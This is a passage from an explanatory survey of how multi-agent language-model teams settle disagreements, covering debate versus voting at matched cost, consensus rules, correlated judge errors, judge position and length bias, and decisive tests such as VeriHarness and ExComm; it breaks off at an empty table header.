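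The third approach is to check the answers. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Debate Helps*, start with the questions on which some agent has the right answer but the majority is wrong. Debate can gain by recovering these answers, or by finding a right answer that nobody proposed at first. It can lose by spoiling answers that the vote got right:

$$\text{gain over voting} = HR + MI - VL$$

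Here $H$ is the share of questions on which the majority outvoted a right answer, $M$ is the share on which no agent had the right answer, and $V$ is the share on which the vote was right. $R$ and $I$ are the fractions of $H$ and $M$ that debate gets right, and $L$ is the fraction of $V$ that it turns wrong. Suppose that out of 100 questions, the vote gets 70 right, outvotes a right answer on 15, and no agent has the right answer on the other 15. If debate corrects 6 of the outvoted questions and 1 that no agent had right, but turns 4 right answers wrong, the total rises by 3 to 73.

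In the tally model, checking adds counts. An agent's belief in the right answer rises if that answer's share of the new counts is larger than the agent's current belief in it, which in the earlier example means more than 60%. Checking can therefore lower belief in the right answer if it mostly confirms a popular mistake.

Zhao and colleagues tested whether agents respond to evidence in this way by taking saved debates that contained both right and wrong answers and changing only the messages that one agent read. Three short messages in favour of the right answer raised average accuracy from 32.5% to 65.5%. Accuracy rose by 56 and 58 percentage points for OLMo-3-7B on the two sets of questions, but by only 14 and 4 points for Qwen3-4B.

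An agent that believed whatever it read would also pass that test. In a more informative test, they took right and wrong arguments of equal length, removed every mention of the answer, and compared the effects. On both sets of questions, both models leaned further towards the right answer after reading the right argument. These agents were therefore responding at least partly to the reasoning, which the simple tally model leaves out.

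### How quickly disagreement disappears

Debate can make a team unanimous without making it much more accurate. In *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (Shu, 2026), seven models from seven providers judged whether 600 computer programs were correct. Seven other models had written the programs, and a full set of tests established which worked.

The judges first voted without seeing one another's verdicts. In each of three further rounds, they saw their six peers' previous verdicts, anonymized and in random order, with up to 400 characters of reasoning for each. The table covers the 291 programs for which every judge gave a readable verdict in every round.

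| Round | Unanimous | Majority correct | Split 4–3 | Verdicts changed since last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before debate | 39.5% | 91.8% | 10 programs | – |
| 1 | 95.2% | 92.4% | 2 | 11.8% |
| 2 | 98.6% | 92.4% | 0 | 0.7% |
| 3 | 99.3% | 92.4% | 0 | 0.1% |

Unanimity rose by 56 percentage points in a single round, while accuracy rose by less than one point, a net gain of two correctly judged programs. On a slightly larger set of 323 programs, judges who changed their verdict moved towards the majority they had been shown 96.3% of the time.

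Before the debate, the majority was wrong about 24 programs, and at least one judge dissented on 16 of them. After three rounds, it was wrong about 22, and all of those verdicts were unanimous. Rechecking only the split decisions would therefore no longer have caught any of the mistakes.

Shu also tested whether outside evidence could still correct the panel. Shu ran each program on a fifth of its tests and counted the result as one vote in place of a judge's. With seven judges, replacing one vote can change the outcome only if the split is 4–3, because a majority of five or more still has at least four votes after losing one.

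Replacing each judge in turn for all 291 programs gives 2,037 substitutions. Before the debate, 8 of them corrected the panel's decision and none made it worse. After each of the three rounds, no substitution changed the decision. The eight corrections involve only two programs, since replacing any of the four judges in a 4–3 majority has the same effect. Two programs are too few to estimate how much such a check would help in general, but replacing one judge cannot change the majority decision of any panel that has stopped disagreeing.

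The judges might have agreed because they found one another's arguments convincing. Shu repeated the first round under three other conditions to find out, using 280 programs on which 43.2% of the original verdicts were unanimous:

- **No peers.** Each judge took a second careful look without seeing any other verdict. Unanimity rose to 83.6%, which is 79.6% of the rise in the full debate.
- **Labels only.** Judges saw their peers' real verdicts but no reasoning. This produced 91.5% of the rise.
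- **Random labels.** Judges saw invented verdicts, unrelated to the program, with stock justifications. Unanimity rose to 78.2%, less than with no peers at all. In a closely overlapping set of programs, 89.5% of the changed verdicts followed the invented majority.

Showing judges real reasoning in addition to real verdicts raised unanimity by only 4.3 points (95% confidence interval 0.7 to 8.1). Most of the convergence therefore came from asking the judges to reconsider, and the verdicts they saw influenced which way they moved. The design left little room for argument, since judges saw short excerpts and could write at most 400 tokens. The full debate also made the prompt longer, which could explain part of the small difference.

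More than half of the programs dropped out because at least one judge gave a reply that the software could not read as a verdict. Programs with a close first vote were more likely to drop out. Of the 277 programs lost in the first round, 31.1% had started with a 4–3 split, compared with 3.7% of those that remained. The 291 programs are therefore easier than the original 600, only 25.0% of which had a unanimous first vote.

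One judge, Doubao-Seed-1.6, was involved in 256 of those 277 losses. Without it, unanimity among the other six judges rose from 55.4% to 95.3% in one round, so the collapse does not depend on that model. Unanimity also rose in a smaller test on maths problems, from 73.8% to 97.2%.

For a team that has a test available, the practical lesson is to run it on the split decisions before asking anyone to reconsider.

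### Debate and voting at equal cost

Agents in a debate have to read as well as write, so a fair comparison has to count the reading. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gives a formula for this. Suppose $K$ agents answer in $T$ rounds, and from the second round on, each reads the other $K-1$ answers from the previous round. The debate then costs as much as

$$k = KT + (T-1)K(K-1)r$$

independent answers, where $r$ is the length of an answer divided by the combined length of the question and answer. With three agents, three rounds and a question as long as the answer, $k = 9 + 6 = 15$. So the debate should compete with a vote over 15 answers, although many papers have compared debate with a single one.

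Ferreira and colleagues matched the number of answers instead, which is more generous to debate. Three agents debated for three rounds, and the alternative was a vote over nine independent answers from the same model. These are the averages for 23 models on 100 questions of each type:

| Questions | One agent | Debate | Vote over nine answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 91.2% | 91.5% | 90.6% |
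| School maths problems | 87.9% | 91.2% | 91.0% |
| Academic subjects | 69.9% | 76.5% | 76.8% |
| Common sense | 72.6% | 78.3% | 80.6% |

Debate and voting showed no statistically significant difference in performance except on common-sense questions, where voting did better. Debate used 3.4 times as many tokens as voting and took 1.6 times as long. In a separate test of debate with mixed teams, accuracy rose from 84.6% to 87.2% after the first exchange and then stayed nearly level through five rounds.

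Ferreira and colleagues also found a measurement error that could easily affect other studies. In long debates, the transcript can fill the context window and leave the agents no room to answer, and the scoring then counts their empty replies as wrong. In one comparison, debate trailed voting by 1.8 points before they corrected this. With a larger window, the gap shrank to 0.1 points.

Having each agent check its own work can also use fewer tokens than debate. In *The Cost of Consensus*, ten copies of a small model either debated or revised their answers alone, and then voted. With Qwen2.5-7B on hard arithmetic, debate scored 58.8% and used 18,240 tokens per problem, while working alone scored 61.0% and used 5,396. Agents that read reasoning about unrelated problems scored higher still, at 63.2%. With Ministral-3-8B, debate scored 20.7% and working alone 48.3%, although at least one of the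 debaters had the right answer 53.0% of the time. For Llama 3.1 8B, the differences were too small to be conclusive.

In nine published studies, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi found 123 cases where a multi-agent system beat a single answer and a comparison with repeated sampling was also available. In 53 of those cases, the multi-agent system did no better than repeated sampling. The multi-agent systems were on average 4.2 points worse than sampling or methods with a matched budget.

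Some comparisons do favour debate. Zhao and colleagues compared ordinary debate with a vote over 20 answers on a matched budget. Averaged over eight sets of questions, debate led by 3.2 points with Qwen3-4B and by 1.9 with OLMo-3-7B. Most of the Qwen lead comes from one set of 60 moral questions, on which debate scored 50% and voting 30%. Without that set, the Qwen lead is 0.8 points.

In the teams tested, the judge that picks the final answer raised accuracy from 76.1% to only 76.5% when it worked from the agents' first answers. Accuracy reached 78.5% after three rounds, so the exchange itself, and not only the judge, seems to have helped these models.

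Other results are close or mixed. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) describes two studies with matched budgets. In one, a single agent matched or beat five multi-agent designs on questions that require combining several facts, unless the source text was badly corrupted. In the other, debate beat voting by 1.3 points, within the margin of error. Every team built on an 8-billion-parameter model in that study did worse than a single answer from a 70-billion-parameter model of the same family. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) reports that debate was only slightly better than voting on average, because losses on some questions offset wins on others.

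If debate helps on some questions and hurts on others, it may be worth using only when an agent is unsure. In *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (Yoa, Sim and colleagues, 2026), a lead agent answers first. If the token probabilities in its answer suggest doubt, one peer challenges the answer and the leader revises it. If the leader is still unsure, a second peer can follow, and then an expert.

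With Gemini 2.0 Flash on 500 competition maths problems, this method scored 87.2% and used about 1,100 tokens per problem. A vote over seven answers scored 86.4% with 5,200 tokens, and ordinary debate scored 74.8% with 11,800. Running the method five times and voting on the results used about as many tokens as the seven-answer vote and scored 88.0%. That is eight more problems correct than the seven-answer vote, so the saving in tokens is more convincing than the gain in accuracy.

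Several differences between the studies help explain why their results conflict. Stronger models may be better at recognizing a good argument. Zhao and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-3B gained nothing from debate, while the newer Qwen3-4B improved on its initial vote. Most of the studies use small or older models, partly because the strongest models already answer nearly all of the test questions correctly. The results may not carry over to current models working on harder problems.

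Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proves that if all the agents start with the same information, no message between them can add any information about the answer. Debate can still help them reason better, but so can more independent attempts. *Think More or Read More?* (2026) similarly concludes that, with a fixed token budget, debate can beat voting only if other agents' messages let an agent solve questions it otherwise could not, because reading those messages leaves fewer tokens for reasoning.

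When agents hold different facts, no number of independent attempts can replace communication. Suppose three agents each see one coin toss and have to say whether the number of heads is odd. The answer depends on all three tosses, so two agents who pool what they saw can still only guess. But agents also have to share their facts and use them correctly. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi split the evidence between debating agents in a hidden-profile task. The agents beat a vote that had a smaller budget, but still scored below random guessing among the four options.

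## Votes, consensus rules and judges

If agents still disagree after reading each other's answers, a team that needs one answer must have a rule for choosing it. Different rules can pick different answers from the same opinions. Suppose seven agents investigate the app that exits after one message. Three blame the loop, two blame the server and two blame the disk. The loop and disk groups both rank the server second, and the server group ranks the disk second. The loop wins if only first choices count, but the server beats the loop four to three if the agents choose between those two.

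| Rule | What each agent submits | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Simple vote | One answer | The loop wins with 3 votes |
| Ranked vote | All the answers in order | The server wins, because its ranks add up to 12 and those of the others to 15 each |
| Confidence-weighted vote | One answer and a confidence from 0 to 1 | The disk wins if its supporters are 90% sure and everyone else is 50% sure (1.8 against 1.5 and 1.0) |
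| Consensus | Agreement or disagreement with the latest proposal | No result yet, so the discussion continues |
| Judge | An answer with its reasoning | Whatever the judge decides |

The loop has more votes than any other answer but not a majority, which would take four.

Kaesberg and colleagues compared several of these rules in teams of three. If a vote was tied, the agents discussed the question for another round and voted again. If the vote was still tied at the round limit, the first agent's answer stood. Ties were rare except under approval voting, where each agent lists every answer it finds acceptable. The agents often approved every answer, and 59% of the approval-voting debates on one set of exam questions ended without a decision.

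Consensus rules set how many agents must agree. A majority requires more than 50%, a supermajority more than 66%, and unanimity all of them. In a team of three, two agents are enough for a majority or a supermajority. Because agents may never agree unanimously, designers usually add a fallback. *L-MAD* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) accepts a supermajority once time runs out. *SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) uses a majority vote when debating judges cannot all agree. When its judges vote without debating, a tie counts as "undefined".

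A judge that has to produce one answer avoids ties. In *MALLM* (2025), the software that Kaesberg and colleagues used, the judge reads all the agents' solutions and picks one or writes a new one.

### Why a majority can beat its members

The classic argument for voting is the jury theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. It concerns questions with two possible answers. Suppose that each of $K$ voters, with $K$ odd, is right with probability $p$, and that their errors are independent. The majority is then right with probability

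$$P = \sum_{i=(K+1)/2}^{K} \binom{K}{i} p^i (1-p)^{K-i}$$

If each agent is right with probability $p$ above one half, independently of the others, the probability that a majority is right rises towards 1 as the group grows. For seven agents that are each right 80% of the time, the chances of exactly four, five, six and seven being right are 11.5%, 27.5%, 36.7% and 21.0%, so the majority is right 96.7% of the time.

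If each agent is right less than half the time, a majority vote is less accurate than a single agent. Seven independent agents that are each right 40% of the time produce a correct majority only 29% of the time.

### Correlated votes

In practice, agents' errors are often correlated. A standard formula expresses this as a number of "effective" votes. Score each agent 1 on a question if it is wrong and 0 if it is right, and let $v$ be the variance of that score. The average score of $K$ independent agents has variance $v/K$. If every pair of agents has correlation $r$, the variance is $v(1+(K-1)r)/K$ instead, which is what one would get from

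$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{K}{1+(K-1)r}$$

independent votes. Seven votes with $r = 0.5$ therefore have the variance of $7/4 = 1.75$ independent ones. Adding agents with the same correlation can never raise the number above $1/r$, which is 2 in this case.

The formula describes how much the share of wrong votes varies from question to question, but it does not determine how often most votes are wrong. The two imaginary teams below show the difference. Both have seven agents that are each right 80% of the time, every pair has a correlation of 0.5, and which agents are wrong on a given question is random.

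| Agents that are wrong | Team 1 | Team 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64% of questions | 69.2% of questions |
| Three | 28% | – |
| Four | – | 14% |
| Five | – | 16.8% |
| All seven | 8% | – |
| **Majority is right** | **92%** | **69.2%** |

Both teams have 1.75 effective votes, but voting helps Team 1 and makes Team 2 less accurate than a single agent.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how correlated the errors were in a panel of nine models from seven companies. For 1,000 sentence pairs, each labelled by 100 people, the models judged whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391, which gives the panel 2.18 effective votes. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, compared with less than one expected if their errors were independent. When the panel was unanimous, it was right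 90.9% of the time.

The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member was right 71.8% of the time. On two similar tasks, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. A team can identify its best member only by checking the answers, so a team that cannot check them may still prefer a vote.

Some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, since Kohli counts the most common human label as correct. But on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel still had only 2.67 effective votes. Using different companies' models did little to reduce the correlation. The three most correlated pairs of models were all from different companies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest correlation, at 0.60.

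*SynthAVE* (2026), a system for labelling e-commerce data, used 21 combinations of model and prompt as judges. The correlation between judges was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families. The 21 votes were equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes, known as effective votes, yet the panel was more accurate than every individual judge. When small models marked answers with the solution in front of them, Laddha and colleagues found that three-judge panels added only 0.06 percentage points to the best judge's 89.55%. A low number of effective votes is therefore a reason to doubt that a larger panel will help, but a team has to measure the panel's accuracy separately.

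### Voting compared with consensus

Kaesberg and colleagues reported that, with Llama 3 8B, voting improved performance by 13.2 percentage points on reasoning tasks, and consensus improved it by 2.8 points on knowledge tasks. Both figures are averages over three sets of questions and exclude approval voting because it so often failed to reach a decision.

The table shows voting's lead over consensus for each set, with a minus sign where consensus was ahead. The maths results come from Kaesberg's master's thesis, *Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations* (2024). The thesis describes the same experiments in more detail, so it is not an independent replication.

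| Questions | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (knowledge) | −2.3 | +1.1 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | −4.9 | −2.6 |
| GPQA (knowledge) | −1.3 | −0.6 |
| SQuAD 2.0 (finding answers in a text) | +13.1 | +13.5 |
| StrategyQA (several steps of reasoning) | +0.2 | +1.0 |
| MuSR (murder mysteries) | +26.4 | −1.3 |
| Hard maths problems | −1.3 | −11.2 |

Two thirds of voting's 13.2-point advantage comes from the murder mysteries. Kaesberg warns that the smaller model had trouble following the instructions for these when it answered alone or by consensus. The larger model had no such trouble, and voting's lead on the mysteries disappeared. With the larger model, voting still led by 4.4 points on the original three reasoning sets, and consensus led by 0.7 points on the knowledge sets.

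Consensus did better than voting on SQuAD with both models, although the score there measures how many words an answer has in common with the reference, not the percentage of correct answers. Consensus also did better on questions that the text does not answer. On hard maths, the larger model scored 23.2% with consensus and 12.0% with voting, but a single agent reasoning step by step scored 26.7%.

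The experiment's voting and consensus teams also differed in how long they talked, which can itself affect accuracy. Voting teams always talked for at least three rounds and averaged 3.38, while consensus teams stopped as soon as enough agents agreed and averaged 1.42. In Kaesberg's rough timings, voting took about 15 times as long as a single agent reasoning step by step, and consensus took about five times as long as the single agent.

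The thesis also tested a judge. With the larger model, the judge beat the voting average on four of the seven sets, including StrategyQA (82.9% against 80.5%), and lost on the other three.

Nguyen and colleagues compared the rules on a legal task. The agents read articles of the Japanese Civil Code and decided whether a statement followed from them. These are average scores over three years of test questions, 264 in total:

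| Model | Best method without a team | Consensus | Ranked vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 90.0% | 88.6% | 85.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.5% | 88.5% | 84.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 83.0% | 87.2% | 89.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73.1% | 64.5% | 68.5% |

Consensus did better than voting with the two larger models but worse with the two smaller ones. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that weaker agents accept flawed arguments too easily when they have to agree. The gaps between the rules were only 2 to 4 points, and some averages varied by about 3 points between runs, so chance could explain part of the pattern.

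Kaesberg and colleagues recommend voting for reasoning tasks, but voting would have been the wrong choice for the larger models on this task. Neither rule is reliably better across tasks and models, so a team would have to try both on its own work.

Voting does have the practical advantage of recording how divided the agents were. In the legal study, unanimous votes by mid-sized models were right about 70% of the time, while split votes were right 48% of the time, no better than guessing between yes and no. A team can use such splits to decide which questions to refer to a person.

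### When a minority should prevail

A vote treats every agent alike, which is a mistake if some are much more reliable than others. Suppose one agent that is right 95% of the time says yes, and two that are right 60% of the time say no. If their errors are independent and both answers were equally likely beforehand, the probability that the answer is yes is

$$\frac{0.95 \times 0.4 \times 0.4}{0.95 \times 0.4 \times 0.4 + 0.05 \times 0.6 \times 0.6} \approx 0.89$$

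The best voting rule for independent agents gives each vote a weight of $\log(p/(1-p))$, where $p$ is the probability that the agent is right. If an agent that is right 95% of the time disagrees with two that are each right 60% of the time, its vote has a weight of 2.94 and theirs have 0.41 each, so its answer is chosen.

Teams seldom know how likely each agent is to be right, and weighting votes by accuracy helps little if the agents are about equally good. When Kohli weighted nine judges by their accuracy on other questions, the panel's score rose only from 72.0% to 72.2%.

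In *Minority Sentinel*, He, Qiao and colleagues (2026) tried to use the way a debate went to identify when the minority was right. Agents running on GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 1,754 questions, debated for two rounds and voted. They split two to one on 686 questions, and the minority was right on 175 of those (25.5%). Overruling the majority improves accuracy only if more than half of the reversals are right, because each wrong reversal cancels out a right one.

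| Who decides whether to overrule | Right reversals | Wrong reversals | Precision | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, after reading the debate | 70 | 94 | 42.7% | −1.37 points |
| Trained classifier | 39 | 9 | 81.2% | +1.71 points |

The classifier is a set of decision trees that estimates the probability that the minority is right. It uses 22 features of the debate, such as whether the minority kept its answer throughout, whether it introduced new arguments, and how often agents endorsed each side's reasoning. GPT-4o supplies eight of the features, including scores for the quality of each side's reasoning. The classifier overrules the majority only when its estimate is above a threshold, which the researchers set so that the classifier would overturn at most 5% of correct majorities.

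He and colleagues attribute the judge's poor result to blind spots it shares with the debaters. It may instead have been too willing to intervene. It overruled the majority more than three times as often as the classifier did, and it had no similar threshold for doing so. The classifier also had the advantage of learning from debates with known answers.

Its gain is probably somewhat overstated, because the researchers chose each question set's threshold using the same questions they scored. The best single threshold for all the sets, also chosen in hindsight, gained 1.08 points. Results varied by subject. All 11 reversals on school maths problems were right. On common-sense questions, the minority was right in 47% of the splits, but the classifier made only five reversals, and two of them were wrong.

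Sakai, Song and Larson (2026), in *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?*, let uncertain voters pass on part of their vote. They drew 128 answers to each question from one small model, Qwen3-1.7B, and divided them into 16 groups of eight. The procedure then has four steps:

1. Each group votes for its most common answer.
2. It keeps a share $\alpha$ of its vote for that answer. The more its eight answers agree, the larger the share.
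3. It passes the rest to other groups, favouring those whose written reasoning is similar to its own.
4. Those groups treat the votes they receive in the same way, until every vote has settled on an answer.

Suppose that $k$ of the $n$ groups support answer A and the other $m$ support B, with A in the lead. Let $\lambda$ be the share of a side's passed-on votes that goes to the other side. If all the groups on a side behave alike, B wins when

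$$n\left(\frac{1-\alpha_A}{\alpha_A}\lambda_A - \frac{1-\alpha_B}{\alpha_B}\lambda_B\right) > k - m$$

A minority can therefore win if the majority is unsure and its reasoning has more in common with the minority's. On one philosophy question, a wrong answer led 10 votes to 6. Its supporters had reached it by unrelated arguments and passed 53% of their spare votes to the correct answer. The left-hand side came to 5.4, more than the lead of 4, and the correct answer won 8.94 to 7.06.

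On 12,032 exam questions, delegation scored 42.2% and majority voting scored 40.7%. But Sakai and colleagues counted every tied majority vote as wrong, so some of the gain may come from breaking ties rather than overruling majorities. Delegation also selects the wrong answer when the model is consistently wrong.

The same experiment suggests that consistency between answers is a better basis for weighting votes than the model's own confidence ratings. The quarter of answers that the model rated most highly were right 32.1% of the time, below the average of 35.4%, while the quarter of groups with the most consistent answers were right 58.6% of the time. However, the experiment used only one small model at a high temperature, and Kaesberg found that showing voters several kinds of confidence score, including one based on consistency, made no clear difference.

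### Judges that favour a position or a length

A judge that compares two agents' reports may be influenced by their order or length. Researchers have mostly measured this on summaries and chatbot answers, but comparing agents' reports is much the same task.

In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four models summarize 200 science articles from *The Guardian* and four judges compare the summaries in pairs. The longer summary won 74% of the comparisons that had a winner. This alone does not prove bias, since a longer summary can contain more information. But when the researchers held every summary to about a tenth of its article's length, the longer one still won 57%, although the average difference in length was now about one word.

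The judges also saw each pair of summaries in both orders. Reversing the order changed between 24% and 53% of the verdicts, depending on the judge and the layout of the prompt. A judge choosing at random would change its verdict half the time. The judges usually preferred the summary next to the article, which was the first one if the article was at the top of the prompt and the second if it was at the bottom.

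The favoured position also varies in other measurements. In *Who Judges Matters* (2026), a panel that included Llama, Qwen and Gemma models chose the first answer 77.8% of the time. In *BayesJudge* (2026), which showed judges each pair of summaries in both orders, Claude Haiku 4.5 picked the second position both times for 794 pairs and the first position both times for only one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had a much weaker preference, picking the second position both times for 68 pairs and the first for 38.

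*Reliability without Validity* (2026) measured position bias in 21 judges by how far the win rate of the answer shown first was from 50%. The difference ranged from 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B. Reasoning models and the strongest models generally had less position bias than small, cheap ones.

The usual remedy for position bias is to ask the judge twice, reversing the order of the options the second time, and accept only a verdict that stays the same. This doubles the number of judge calls and can leave few verdicts to use. *Who Judges Matters* estimates that Gemma chose the option in first position about 88% of the time when it saw only one order, so most of its verdicts would flip when the order was reversed and be discarded.

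Zarei and colleagues reduced judges' inconsistency by 44% to 65% by letting them call two summaries equal and having them assess each criterion before deciding. They had no human ratings to compare with, so they could not tell whether the judges also became more accurate.

Length is easier to control, but asking for a word count is not enough. The four models' first drafts were within 10% of the target only 7% to 60% of the time. The researchers had a program count the words and send each draft back until it was the right length.

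## Settling a disagreement with a decisive test

A decisive test gives the agents new evidence, because its result depends on which answer is right, while a vote or a judge picks from the answers they have already given. For example, agents might disagree about whether saving or the server causes an app to exit after one message. If the app stays open once someone turns off saving, then saving is the cause, even if most of the agents blamed the server.

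### The procedure

1. The team states the disputed claim narrowly enough that the rival answers cannot all be true. "The app has trouble after the first message" fits every theory, but "the app exits because saving the first message fails" does not.
2. Agents propose checks, and each side writes down what it expects each check to show.
3. The team chooses a check on which the predictions differ, taking its cost into account.
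4. An agent runs the check and keeps the raw output.
5. The team drops every answer whose prediction failed.
6. If one answer is left, or no affordable check would separate the remaining ones, the team stops. Otherwise it goes back to step 2.

Writing the predictions down before the test makes it harder to explain a result away. Suppose Agent C blames the disk, and the app still exits with saving turned off. Agent C can suggest that the setting did not take effect. That may be true, but it is less convincing if Agent C agreed beforehand that the test was fair. Predictions can also show that two agents expect the same result from every check anyone can think of, in which case no test will settle their disagreement.

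As Shu's results suggest, the check should come before the agents see one another's verdicts.

### How much a check is worth

Some checks separate the rival answers better than others. A standard measure of this is expected information gain, which the statistician Dennis Lindley proposed in 1956. It starts from the team's uncertainty before the check, or entropy. If the team gives answer $i$ a probability of $b_i$, the entropy in bits is

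$$H(b) = -\sum_i b_i \log_2 b_i$$

Entropy is zero when the team is certain and 1 bit when two answers are equally likely. The expected gain from a check $t$ is the entropy before it minus the average entropy after it:

$$\text{Gain}(t) = H(b) - \sum_r P(r)\,H(b \mid r)$$

Here $P(r)$ is the probability of result $r$, and $H(b \mid r)$ is the entropy that remains once the team has seen that result.

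Suppose exactly one of the three theories about the app is right. The team gives the loop a probability of 0.5 and the server and the disk 0.25 each. The entropy is 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.25 × 2 = 1.5 bits.

A developer could force the loop to repeat. If the app then stays open, the loop was the cause and no uncertainty remains. If the app still exits, the server and the disk are equally likely causes, which leaves 1 bit of uncertainty. Each result has a probability of 0.5, so the test reduces the expected uncertainty by 1 bit, from 1.5 bits to 0.5.

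Turning off saving separates the disk from the other two causes. With a probability of 0.25, the app stays open, which settles the dispute. Otherwise, the loop and the server now have probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3, which leaves 0.92 bits of uncertainty. The expected gain is 1.5 − 0.75 × 0.92 = 0.81 bits. Sending another message to the unmodified app gains nothing, because it would exit under all three theories.

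Checks also differ in cost. The times below are invented for illustration.

| Check | What it separates | Gain (bits) | Minutes | Gain per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Force the loop to repeat | Loop from the rest | 1.00 | 10 | 0.10 |
| Turn off saving | Disk from the rest | 0.81 | 2 | 0.41 |
| Connect to a stand-in server | Server from the rest | 0.81 | 10 | 0.08 |
| Record every event up to the exit | All three | 1.50 | 15 | 0.10 |
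| Send another message | Nothing | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Turning off saving is the best first step here, although two other checks are more informative. It takes 2 minutes, and there is a 75% chance that the app still exits. If it does, forcing the loop takes another 10 minutes and settles the rest, so this order takes 2 + 0.75 × 10 = 9.5 minutes on average. The reverse order averages 11 minutes, and recording everything takes 15. Information gained per minute is only a rule of thumb, because a quick first check can leave a question that takes a long time to answer.

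The probabilities will usually be rough guesses, and agents' stated confidence is a poor source for them. But whatever the probabilities are, a check can't help settle the disagreement if all the rival hypotheses predict the same result.

### Testing claims in documents and spreadsheets

*VeriHarness* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to office work such as reports and spreadsheets. A model attempts the same task ten times, and fresh copies of it then check the results. The copies have no answer key, but they can open the source files, run code and recompute figures.

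One copy, the resolver, deals with the claims on which the attempts differ. In the researchers' example, two attempts put a company's revenue at 100 million and cite a draft report, while a third puts it at 120 million and cites the final report. The resolver works as follows:

1. It finds the disputed claim and lists the candidate values.
2. It traces each value to its source or calculation, in this case the two reports.
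3. It picks the check that it expects to separate the candidates best. Rereading the reports would be useless, since each figure matches its own source. The resolver looks at the version history instead.
4. It discards any value that the result contradicts. The final report replaced the draft, so 100 million goes.
5. It closes the claim if the evidence settles it. If the evidence contradicts every candidate, the resolver enters a new value only if the evidence establishes one. Otherwise it leaves the claim open.

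The best check is defined as the one with the largest expected information gain, but the model estimates this gain informally and never calculates it.

A second copy, the challenger, looks for errors in what all the attempts agree on. In the example, it finds that the currency should be euros, not dollars. A third copy reads both sets of findings, chooses the best attempt and can correct it.

On tasks from banking, law and consulting, Claude Opus 4.8's ten attempts disagreed about 775 claims. The most common value was right for only 47% of these claims, but at least one attempt had the right value for 74%, so a resolver could gain up to 27 percentage points by choosing better among the attempts' values.

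Zhang and colleagues tested the system on five sets of tasks with two models. These are the average scores:

| Method | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| A single attempt | 47.2 | 49.6 |
| Majority vote over ten attempts | 47.5 | 50.4 |
| **Choosing an attempt** | | |
| Ordinary agent with the same tools | 49.4 | 51.6 |
| VeriHarness | 51.6 | 53.7 |
| **Choosing and correcting an attempt** | | |
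| Ordinary agent with the same tools | 50.7 | 53.1 |
| VeriHarness without its written advice | 51.3 | 53.8 |
| VeriHarness with the challenger only | 50.0 | 52.6 |
| VeriHarness with the resolver only | 51.5 | 54.3 |
| Full VeriHarness | 53.4 | 56.1 |

The resolver alone achieves about 70% of the full system's gain over a single attempt. The system helps more when the attempts disagree. On the banking, law and consulting tasks, the attempt VeriHarness chose with Opus scored 6.1 points above the average attempt when the ten answers differed and 0.6 points above when they matched.

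Much of VeriHarness's improvement depends on advice that people wrote in advance. It comes with 18 short guides, some with scripts, on matters such as which evidence should decide a dispute about a spreadsheet and how to rank that evidence by authority. Without the guides, the system beat an ordinary agent with the same tools by only 0.6 or 0.7 points. The guides added about two more points. Looking for a check that separates the candidates seems to help mainly when the model has guidance on where such evidence is usually found.

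Opus can also write this kind of advice itself. The guides it wrote from its failures on practice tasks did better than the human-written guides on new tasks from both task sets tested.

Choosing an attempt cost $1.44 per task with Gemini and $3.92 with Opus, and correcting it as well cost about three times as much. Producing the attempts is more expensive. The researchers spent over $100,000 on about 26,000 attempts, or roughly $4 each, so a set of ten costs around $40. Testing therefore adds little expense for a team that already has several conflicting reports, but a team with only one would also have to pay for more attempts.

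### Testing while the agents are still working

VeriHarness waits until every attempt is complete, and by then an early mistake may have spoiled everything after it. *ExComm* (2026) describes a system that intervenes earlier. Four agents work on the same problem, and each keeps a short list of the facts it has established. After every step, a separate checker compares the lists, picks out claims that cannot all be true, and investigates them with its own tools. It sends its findings only to the agents whose claims conflict.

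In the paper's example, the agents need the largest two-digit number divisible by both 6 and 8. One answers 96 and the other answers 72. The checker runs code and confirms that both numbers are divisible by 6 and 8. This doesn't settle the disagreement, so the checker picks 96 because it is larger. That is correct, but if both agents had missed a larger valid number, comparing their answers would not have revealed it.

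Among four independent agents running on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, most errors contradicted something that another agent believed at the time (71.5% in competition maths and 67.0% in research tasks). All four agents shared 5.6% of the maths errors and 13.6% of the research errors. For the remaining errors, no other agent had addressed the point. Language models classified the errors, and they counted a contradiction even if the other agent was also wrong.

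The checker can make mistakes too. *ExComm* allows for this by adding the checker's finding to an agent's list without deleting the agent's earlier beliefs. When the checker once confused the units and "corrected" a valid calculation, the agents noticed the mistake and still answered correctly.

With Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the full system averaged 46.2% over five sets of questions. Four independent agents with a majority vote scored 39.8%, and a version of multi-agent debate scored 41.0%. But *ExComm* also tells agents to change their plans when they are all trying the same approach, and this accounts for much of the benefit:

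| System | Maths | Hardest research tasks | Errors corrected (maths) | Errors corrected (research) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
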